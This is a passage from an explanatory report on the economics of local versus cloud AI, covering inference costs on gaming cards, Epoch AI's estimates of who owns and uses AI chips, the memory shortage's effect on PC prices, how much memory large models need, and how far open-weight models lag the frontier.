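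The home card is cheaper in every row, though. The data centre's advantage in this example comes entirely from sharing, and its chips are an expensive way to run a model this small. The $0.02 is somewhat theoretical, since the card could hold 50 conversations only if they were very short, but other evidence also suggests that home cards can run small models cheaply. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports an RTX 5090 renting for $0.37 an hour in May 2026. When kept full of requests to a 3-billion-weight model, the card processed a million tokens for about half a cent. Data centres buy the more expensive chips partly because larger models and longer conversations don't fit on a home card.

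Market prices are a useful check on the estimate. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, hosts charged $0.45 per million output tokens in August 2025 for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of this size. That is about three times the estimated cost, which is unsurprising because hosts need a profit and customers send long documents. The home user in the example produces 92 million tokens a year. Buying them at that price would cost about $41, plus a smaller charge for input. Producing them at home would cost $22 in electricity, and the card loses $667 in value each year.

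Cheaper closed models cost more than that but still less than the card. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) lists prices from June 2026, including $1.25 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 nano and $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. At those prices, the same year of output would cost between $115 and $138.

A business with enough work to keep its own hardware busy can get the savings of sharing without a data centre. Knoop and Holtmann calculated how long an RTX 5090 takes to pay for itself compared with paying for GPT-5 nano, at January 2026 prices. At 30 million tokens a day it takes 292 days. At one million a day it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years, by which time the card would no longer be in use. These are best cases that assume short requests, and long documents multiply the payback period by 5 to 30. Knoop and Holtmann also report a payback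 of four days against Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model, but the small open-weight models that run on the card can't replace it for difficult work.

### The return of the thin client

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Thin Is In* (2026) that AI is bringing back the thin client, since a chatbot works about as well on a cheap phone as on an expensive computer. An agent needs even less from the device, because the user only states a task and receives the result. Even OpenClaw, a popular agent program that people run on their own computers, uses models in the cloud for inference by default.

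He gives three reasons to expect the work to stay there:

1. Computing power is not yet good enough for what people want from AI, so work goes to the best chips, which are in large data centres.
2. Larger models and longer contexts give better results, so work goes where there is the most memory.
3. The equipment is so expensive that it makes sense to spread the cost over millions of users and keep it busy.

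The third reason is the one the cost table supports, and it applies even when a small model would do. The first two depend on the task. If a home model can tidy up a letter well, better chips and more memory in a data centre don't matter much. Thompson accepts that local AI could compete if smaller models became good enough, someone found a better way to handle context, and home machines had far more memory. He doubts that this will happen soon, partly because AI companies' demand for memory chips is making home computers more expensive. He thinks people may have settled into working through the cloud by then.

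His third reason applied to mainframes too, until processors became cheap enough to leave idle. People can also afford to leave an AI-capable chip idle if they bought it for some other purpose.

### The case for running AI at home

Many people already own such a chip, usually for games, so their only extra cost is electricity. In the example, electricity costs about 24 cents per million tokens, roughly half of what hosts charged for Qwen3-32B. Thompson also concedes this, calling local inference "free" apart from the user's electricity.

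The saving from running AI locally is larger for simple, repetitive jobs. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* puts the daily cost of classifying 100,000 sensor readings at $32.10 with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with about six cents of electricity for a small model on an old laptop graphics chip. The comparison leaves out the laptop's price, but at those rates the cloud service would cost as much as a laptop within a couple of months.

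Local AI has other advantages that cost per token doesn't measure. It works on a train or during an outage. Its privacy matters most to people such as doctors and lawyers, who have a duty of confidentiality and may reasonably pay several times as much for it. Local AI also avoids the delay of sending a request over the network, but its slower chip often adds more delay than this saves.

*Intelligence per Watt* is the largest attempt to measure how much work personal machines could take over. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran more than 20 models on eight accelerators, from the M4 Max to data-centre chips. Each model used at most 20 billion weights per token. They divided each model's accuracy by the power the chip drew. The roughly one million queries included 500,000 real messages to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning questions and two smaller sets of exam questions. For the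 chat messages, a judge model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and a tie counted as a success.

The paper's best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of these queries. This figure counts a query as handled if any of the models got it right, but a home user can't know in advance which model that will be. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, handled 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best local model two years earlier, in 2023. It did better on chat (88.9%) than on reasoning (64.9%), and it needs a personal computer with an unusually large memory.

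Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same two years, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. But when both chips ran the same model, the B200 had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max. Those tests also gave each chip one query at a time, which favours the home machine. When the B200 handled 64 queries at once, it produced about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max, with both running Qwen3-8B.

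The energy argument for local AI therefore depends on routing, or sending easy requests to a small local model and hard ones to a large model in the cloud. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, using four small models on M4 Max machines and Qwen3-235B on an H200 that handled 16 queries at once. Compared with sending everything to the large model, a perfect router cut energy use by 80% and cost by 74%. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time still cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%.

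The researchers acknowledge that these savings come mainly from using smaller models. A data centre can use smaller models too, and could probably save more by running the easy requests in large batches. The cost figures already use the prices that online hosts charge for the small models. Routing is a good reason not to use a frontier model for everything, but the main reasons to run the small model at home are others, such as privacy and hardware that people already own.

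Most of these queries needed only one reply. In a small additional test with 80 multi-step tasks at a computer's command line, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded on 37.5% when run on an M4 Max and 39.7% on eight data-centre chips. The M4 Max took about 11 times as long and used nearly three times as much energy per query.

Many of the same researchers also studied agents in *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026). When they replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B inside existing agent programs, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points, partly because the programs' instructions and tools were designed for a particular cloud model. The researchers then had a frontier model study the local system's failures and propose changes to its prompts, tools, settings and weights. They kept a change only if it helped on separate test questions without doing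 much harm elsewhere.

After this tuning, the local systems matched or beat the best cloud model on four of eight benchmarks and came within 3.2 points of it on average. They also finished tasks about four times as fast. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the cost per query was about 800 times lower, but this figure counts only fees to AI companies and leaves out the cost of local computing, so the result is more encouraging on quality than on cost. The finished system runs entirely on the user's device, but tuning it for a new kind of work requires a frontier model in a data centre.

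## Who owns the computers that run AI today?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Nearly 4 million of those are TPUs, which Google designs itself. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

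The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, when manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in all. The second and last rows are the remainders after subtracting the other rows from the totals.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Rough share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 34% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
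| Chinese companies together | 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

CoreWeave is the largest "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out AI chips. Dozens of smaller neoclouds probably own many of the computers counted in the last row.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Few companies publish how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales. Nvidia matters most because its chips make up most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's method for Nvidia goes roughly like this:

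1. Estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, using the revenue it reports and outside estimates of its prices.
2. Find the share that went to the largest buyers. Nvidia tells investors this from time to time, and the answer for 2024 and 2025 was usually about half of its data-centre revenue.
3. Divide that share among the companies, using financial analysts' estimates. Analysts put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data-centre products bring in about 88% of the total, so Microsoft accounts for roughly 21% of data-centre revenue.
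4. Compare the result with what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment. Meta's estimated share implied that Nvidia was getting a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, which seemed unlikely during a rush to build AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%.
5. Allow for bulk discounts, because a company that pays less per chip gets more chips for the same money.

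The last step has a simple formula. If buyers with a discount *d* make up a share *h* of the market, then each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If half the chips are sold at a 10% discount, a discounted buyer's share of the chips is its share of the revenue multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Microsoft's 21% of the revenue would then be about 22% of the chips.

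Ownership of the other manufacturers' chips is easier to estimate. Epoch AI assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range. The range for Google's TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

The third step is the weakest. The newest analyst estimates in the calculation date from January 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during that year, so manufacturers sold about two-thirds of the compute in the table after the last proper breakdown of buyers. Nvidia kept reporting the combined share of its largest customers throughout 2025, which makes the 71% total more reliable than the split between individual companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI also gives a figure of about 60% for the same five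 companies, but this covers only Nvidia chips.

The count has several gaps. It records who owns the chips but not which country they are in. It includes chips that a customer has bought but not yet plugged in. Some data centres belong partly to outside investors. Others are collateral for loans, so a lender may have a claim on chips that the table lists as a technology company's.

The count covers only AI chips built for data centres, so the 71% leaves out gaming cards, laptops and phones. This is the most important gap for comparing the cloud with personal ownership, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much AI computing ordinary people's machines could do together.

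### Owners and users

Some of the best-known AI developers own almost none of the chips they use. In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. The figures in this table come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Range | Whose chips |
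|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

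OpenAI's number is one of the more reliable, because the company has disclosed how much power its data centres can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew faster than its power capacity, about 17-fold over those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside the parent companies knows how they divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a lot of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

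The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were working worldwide at the end of 2025 if new chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. The five developers would be using 38% of the supply in the first case and 51% in the second. The rest goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and work in areas such as biology and robotics.

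That share is likely to rise. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's stock triples. Their share would then grow by a third every year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. That pace may not last, because the AI industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year on chips and buildings.

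The companies that own AI chips often compete with the companies that rent them. Google supplies Anthropic with compute and also sells Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. SpaceX's xAI division built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to develop its own models. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, even though Google owns more AI compute than any other company.

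The Colossus deal moved hundreds of thousands of chips from one developer's use to another's without changing who owned them, so ownership figures alone would not show this change. Figures for use alone would make OpenAI look like the best-equipped AI developer in the world, even though much of its position depends on contracts with companies that could choose other customers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to want more hardware of their own. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

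### Further up the supply chain

The hyperscalers depend on an even smaller group of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the advanced AI chips made outside China, including Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all the advanced memory.

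Designing its own chips (TPUs) gives Google only limited independence. One industry analyst cited by Epoch AI says that Google couldn't get enough TPUs and had to buy large quantities of Nvidia GPUs.

Ownership is also very uneven between countries. Chinese companies together own less than any one of the four largest American hyperscalers. China's 5% share in the table leaves out chips that buyers smuggled into the country against US export controls. Epoch AI separately estimates these at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Even the top of that range would bring China's share to about 13%, a little more than Meta's. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres abroad, and reportedly do.

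Other governments have been encouraging domestic purchases of AI chips under the label "sovereign AI". Nvidia says these purchases brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Companies usually own the resulting data centres, so a country may gain chips on its soil without its government or citizens owning any.

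### A gaming card on the same scale

The same unit can describe a home machine. According to Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 5090, its top gaming card, can do at most about 838 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and an H100 about 1,979 trillion. By Epoch AI's definition, one card is worth:

838 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.42 H100-equivalents

About 4.1 million such cards would match OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or between 3 and 5.2 million given the uncertainty about its size. Matching all the AI chips in Epoch AI's count would take about 47 million.

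The 0.42 figure overstates the card's performance in training. The card reaches its top speed only if it stores running totals at reduced precision, and its 8-bit speed is halved at the higher precision that training normally needs. At that speed, OpenAI's fleet would equal about 8.2 million cards. For a chatbot with one user, memory bandwidth is the better measure, and the card does well on it, with a little over half the bandwidth of an H100.

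At the $2,000 price from January 2026, 4.1 million cards would cost about $8.2 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion renting compute in 2025. At full power, the cards alone would draw about 2.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for all of OpenAI's data centres. But the cards would be spread across millions of homes with slow connections between them, while OpenAI's chips are in large clusters with very fast connections.

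For one person, though, a gaming card provides a lot of computing power. OpenAI has around a billion users and used about half its 2025 compute for inference. That is less than a thousandth of an H100-equivalent per user, so the owner of an RTX 5090 has nearly 500 times as much. A data centre needs so little per person because its users share the chips. The gaming card has computing power to spare but too little memory to hold a frontier model, and memory has become much more expensive.

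### The memory shortage

A computer's working memory is made of chips called DRAM. AI accelerators use a special form of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The manufacturer stacks several DRAM chips, wires them together vertically and places the stack beside the processor, which lets the accelerator read a model's weights quickly.

HBM and laptop memory compete for the same factories. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a factory moves 10% of its ordinary-memory wafers to HBM, it loses 10% of its ordinary memory output and gains only about a third as many gigabytes of HBM. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. ConsumerAffairs' *AI boom is creating a chip shortage* reports that the big manufacturers are giving priority to servers, where demand is strong and profits are higher.

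The main result has been higher prices. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price must therefore have been about four and a half times as high as a year earlier. In October, a basic DRAM chip for laptops reached $27.50, its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). The research firm TrendForce expected PC memory prices to rise another 13 to 18% in the fourth quarter even as laptop shipments fell, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026).

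People who build or upgrade their own computers noticed the shortage early. Tom's Hardware's *2026 will bring sharpest PC declines in over a decade* (2026) found that the price of one 16-gigabyte memory kit rose from $43.99 in October 2025 to $169.99 by early December. The 32-billion-weight model in the earlier cost comparison needs about that much memory after quantisation.

In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand for memory and drives, citing demand from AI data centres. People who build their own PCs lost one of the main brands they could buy from, but Micron continued to supply memory to PC makers.

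### What it has done to personal computers

In February 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that laptops under $500 would disappear by 2028 because their makers can't absorb the extra cost of memory. It expected PC prices to rise by 17% in 2026 and shipments to fall by 10.4%.

That now looks optimistic. Gibson's *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels* (2026) reports that Gartner's own preliminary count for the third quarter was 55.4 million PCs, 22.4% fewer than a year earlier. HP's shipments fell by 30.9% and Apple's by only 7.1%. *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), from the rival firm IDC, puts the overall fall at 20.1%. Some of the drop occurred because sellers had stocked up before prices rose, but Gartner thinks the main causes were higher prices and a shortage of cheaper models.

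In its December forecast, IDC expects 255 million PCs to ship in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The average PC price would rise by another 15.7% in 2027, to $1,331, according to IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026). IDC expects shipments of phones costing less than $200 to fall more steeply, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. For many people in poorer countries, a phone in that price range is their only computer.

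PC sales can fall without ownership falling, because old computers keep working. Gartner expected consumers to keep their PCs about 20% longer by the end of 2026. If every PC lasted 20% longer, sales could drop by about 17% without reducing the number in use. IDC forecasts that sales in 2027 will be about 23% lower than in 2025. If sales stayed that low for years, the number of PCs in use could shrink somewhat, but neither company forecasts a collapse in ownership.

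The damage is probably greater to local AI than to PC ownership in general. A family can write letters and browse the web on a ten-year-old laptop, but running a good language model takes a lot of memory, which manufacturers are now trying to save. HP has been promoting configurations with less of it. Gartner expected rising prices to keep "AI PCs", which have a processor designed to run AI locally, from making up half of PCs until 2028.

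Renting has also become more expensive, though apparently for a different reason. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% during the year, and thought the most likely cause was OpenAI and Anthropic securing so much compute. Expensive memory still adds to data centres' existing cost advantage, because their customers share the expense.

### Renting a computer instead

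Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has compared companies' own computers to private electricity generators. In a 2008 talk at Startup School, an event for people starting companies, he described a European brewery that had built its own generator before there was a grid. He said that making its own electricity had not made the brewery's beer taste better. The lesson was that a new company should rent its servers from a business like Amazon's and concentrate on its product.

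The comparison was a sales pitch to businesses that would otherwise have run their own servers, though people now often quote it as a prediction about home PCs. It works less well for a person at home. A power company can't read what you write by electric light or change how your lamp works overnight, but the operator of a rented computer may be able to read your files and change the software. Electricity is also the same whoever generates it, so a customer who changes supplier has nothing to move, unlike someone with files on a rented computer.

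Companies rent out PCs, including the cloud-hosted desktops that Amazon and Microsoft offer mainly to employers. When Microsoft launched Windows 365 in 2021, it charged about $20 to $160 a month per worker, depending on the processor, memory and storage. A year of the most expensive version would cost about $1,900, more than IDC's forecast for the average PC price in 2027, although that version had 32 gigabytes of memory and the average PC probably has less. The worker also needs a device to connect with. These services are attractive because somebody else maintains the computer. The shortage would have to get much worse before price alone made them the obvious choice for one person.

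Cloud gaming is a better bargain. In late 2025 Nvidia's GeForce Now rented out time on a powerful gaming machine for about $20 a month, or $240 a year, while an RTX 5090 loses $667 of its value each year under the earlier assumptions. But GeForce Now runs only games that Nvidia supports, so subscribers cannot use it to run an open-weight model as they could with their own gaming card. If many gamers switched to renting, far fewer homes would have a chip capable of running AI, even though those gamers had not made any decision about AI.

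The companies selling these services want more customers, but that isn't evidence of a plan to end personal computers. Gartner, IDC and Counterpoint all attribute the shortage to AI companies' demand for memory, and manufacturers have an ordinary reason to sell to the customers who pay most. Microsoft also earns money from Windows on new PCs, so falling PC sales reduce that income. One example of evidence for a plan would be data-centre owners buying memory they didn't need in order to keep it from PC makers, but nothing in these accounts of the shortage points to that.

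### How long the shortage could last

Memory has had many shortages before, and prices have usually fallen sharply once new factories opened. IDC expects new capacity in 2028 and some relief in the second half of that year, but it has repeatedly pushed its forecast back. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), published that December, said the effects could persist well into 2027. In June 2026, IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) forecast no meaningful relief before the end of 2027.

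PC prices may not fall much even when manufacturers add capacity. IDC expects the average PC to cost $1,300 in 2028, only 2.3% less than in 2027. It thinks manufacturers will offer the new capacity to AI and server customers first, and some supply contracts run until 2030 or 2031. A slump in AI spending might therefore take a long time to lower laptop prices. In *Think PC prices are bad now?*, Hunt (2026) drew the same conclusion from the forecast. In March, an IDC analyst had already called higher prices a "new normal" that would reduce long-term demand (MacTech, 2026).

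This timetable gives some support to Ben Thompson's argument that people may get used to working through the cloud before home machines catch up. In three or four years, a student could finish university using a chatbot and a cheap laptop, without ever owning a computer that could run a good model. No one knows whether such habits would survive cheaper memory. People who had used mainframe terminals for years readily bought personal computers once these were cheap and useful.

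The shortage's effect on what people will own around 2030 is more predictable. Many will still be using PCs they bought before or during the shortage, and many of the newer ones will have less memory than they would have had without it. Software developers write for the machines people have, so local AI may have to run in little memory for some years after memory prices fall.

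## How capable an AI can a person run at home?

Judging by test scores, a person with a top gaming graphics card can run an AI model about as good as the world's best model from a year or so earlier. The strongest open-weight models are closer to the frontier, but they need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, which very few home computers have.

Memory matters more than speed when choosing a model for a home machine. A slow chip only makes the owner wait longer for the answer, as long as the model fits in memory. A model that doesn't fit is almost unusable, because the computer has to keep fetching weights from somewhere slower.

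### Working out whether a model fits

The computer has to hold the model's weights, the stored results for the conversation so far (the context), and some working space for the software:

memory in gigabytes ≈ (billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8) + context + overhead

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes. Quantising it to 4 bits cuts this to 16 gigabytes by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. The software rounds weights in small groups and stores a scale for each group, because otherwise many of the smallest weights would round to zero. If 64 weights share a 16-bit scale, each weight takes up 4.25 bits. Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes per weight, or about 4.3 bits, as a typical figure. At that size, a gigabyte holds a little under two billion weights.

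Epoch AI also allows about 7 gigabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and 2 gigabytes for overhead. The context figure is only a rough guide, because models differ widely in how much they store per token. Epoch AI's allowance is almost 0.9 megabytes per token, while the earlier example of 50 people sharing a card was based on a quarter of a megabyte.

### A 32-billion-weight model on a gaming card

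Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. Using Epoch AI's memory allowances, a 32-billion-weight model needs about 17 gigabytes for its weights and 9 for everything else, so it fits. The largest model that fits has about 40 billion weights.

A long conversation can use up the card's spare memory. Some models write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the context then takes up about 16 gigabytes. The total would be around 35 gigabytes, more than the card can hold. A model that stores only a quarter of a megabyte per token would need 5 gigabytes for the same context and would fit easily.

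The RTX 5090 has become much more expensive since it launched at $1,999. In August 2025, Epoch AI still described it as costing under $2,500. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported prices starting at $6,599 at a large American retailer. In Germany, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) listed the card from €7,176 on 30 November, after some versions had cost almost €9,000 earlier that month. These prices don't include the rest of the PC.

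The earlier cost comparison assumed the card cost $2,000. At $6,599, it would lose about $2,200 in value each year, and using it for an hour a day would cost about $24 per million tokens instead of $7.50. But people who bought one in January could probably sell it for more than they paid.

Cheaper cards have less memory. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes and cost about $2,000, twice its launch price, by the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. With the same allowances, it can hold about 12 billion weights. A laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold fewer, because its operating system and browser also need some of that memory.

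### A mixture of experts on a high-memory desktop

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture of experts splits most of each layer into many smaller blocks, called experts. For each token, a small part of the model called a router scores the experts and sends the token through the few that score highest.

Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. A token takes about 34 billion operations, at two per weight, compared with 794 billion for a dense model of the same size. The computer also reads about 9 gigabytes of weights per token instead of 214, so the model can answer much faster.

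The memory requirement doesn't shrink, because each token may need different experts, and these are chosen only when the model processes that token. Over a few paragraphs, the model will probably use most of them. The owner could leave the experts on a disk and fetch them when needed, but disks are slow. Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* measured a read speed of 11 gigabytes a second on one of the fastest desktops available. Reading all 9 gigabytes from that disk would take about 0.8 seconds per token, or nearly seven minutes for a 500-token answer. Good software can reduce this time by keeping the most-used weights in memory, but the result is still slow.

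With the same allowances as before, the whole model needs about 224 gigabytes, so it fits on a Mac Studio, an Apple desktop, with 256 gigabytes of memory shared by the processor and graphics circuits. The version Engadget tested, with 2 terabytes of storage, cost $11,299. Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026) lists the memory upgrade at $4,400, which suggests that the cheapest version with 256 gigabytes would cost about $9,900.

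A machine with this much memory doesn't always run a better model. Qwen 3.6-27B, a dense model that Alibaba released a few months later, has about a fifteenth as many weights and fits on a gaming card. It uses all 27 billion weights for every token, so it does more arithmetic per token than the larger model. Osman (2026), who heads a company that helps people run AI on their own machines, claims in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that the smaller model beats the larger one. But according to notes published with the talk, Alibaba's own results show the smaller model ahead on some coding tests and the larger one ahead on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Someone who mainly wants help with code might therefore gain little from the more expensive machine.

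### A model with a trillion weights

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. At exactly 4 bits per weight, the weights alone take up 525 gigabytes, more than the 512 gigabytes of memory in the largest Mac Studio.

That machine costs at least $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). In 2025 Apple charged $9,499 for the same amount of memory and storage. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, notes that two 256-gigabyte machines cost less, but they also total 512 gigabytes, so they can't hold the model either.

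The owner can get around this in two ways. One is to quantise the model to 3 bits, which reduces the weights to about 394 gigabytes but leaves only eight possible values for each weight. Epoch AI warns that quantising this heavily tends to reduce the quality of the answers significantly. The other way is to add a 256-gigabyte machine to the 512-gigabyte one and split the model between them, which brings the total hardware cost to about $33,600.

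The table compares these models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The third column uses Epoch AI's 0.54 bytes per weight and adds 9 gigabytes for context and overhead.

| Model | Weights (used per token) | Memory needed | Machine | Price, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-weight dense model | 32 billion (all) | 26 GB | RTX 5090, 32 GB | $6,599, plus a PC |
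| Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion (17 billion) | 224 GB | Mac Studio, 256 GB | $11,299 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 411 GB | Mac Studio, 512 GB | $22,299 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion (49 billion) | 576 GB | Two Mac Studios, 768 GB in all | About $33,600 |

The machine for GLM-5.2 costs about as much as 17 average PCs, even at the PC prices IDC forecasts for 2027. People can own a computer that runs one of the strongest open-weight models, but at these prices mostly businesses and a few enthusiasts will own one.

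### How far behind the frontier are home models?

The frontier lag is the time between a frontier model reaching some level of capability and another class of models reaching it. Epoch AI measured this lag for home machines in August 2025. It took the open-weight models that would fit on the best gaming card of the day, found the top scores at each date, and fitted a straight line to them. It then did the same for the best models of any kind. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

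The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and a little over 7 months on each of two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. Developers can train a model on questions like those in an exam, so the longer lag in people's votes may be closer to what a home user would notice. However, home-sized models were improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, by about 125 points a year compared with 80.

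The models in the study had to fit on the card at 4 bits per weight, but their scores came from public leaderboards and the models' developers. Many of those scores were probably for unquantised versions, which would make the home models look slightly better than they are.

The newest models in that study are from August 2025, but a later Epoch AI dataset, from May 2026, allows a rough update. It rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scores 144.9. It is the hosted version of an open-weight model with 35 billion weights. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3. The frontier therefore passed 144.9 between February and April 2025, which gives a lag of 10 to 12 months.

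This lag is at the long end of Epoch AI's original range. The estimate is based on only one model, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for that model's score is 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months shorter or longer. The table has no ECI score for Gemma 4's 31-billion-weight model, which also fits on the card.

Open-weight models do better when their size isn't limited. Epoch AI found that the best of them lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the frontier was not significantly better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, it resampled them many times and used a generous test, counting the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the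 higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

The four-month figure applies to someone who can run a model the size of GLM-5.2, which usually means renting chips or paying a host rather than using a home computer.

In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, the lag seems to be somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives 4 to 7 months for models released earlier in the year. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

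### Is the gap closing?

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that the cyber gap, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had narrowed. Epoch AI found that the general gap had widened slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. By their count, this time has halved with each era. It was about 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

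The result is based on only three eras and depends on when each one starts. If Cloutier and colleagues had started the current era with GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests than Opus 4.5, the result would have been six months. From their method, they also expect the gap to widen again when a closed developer finds the next big improvement.

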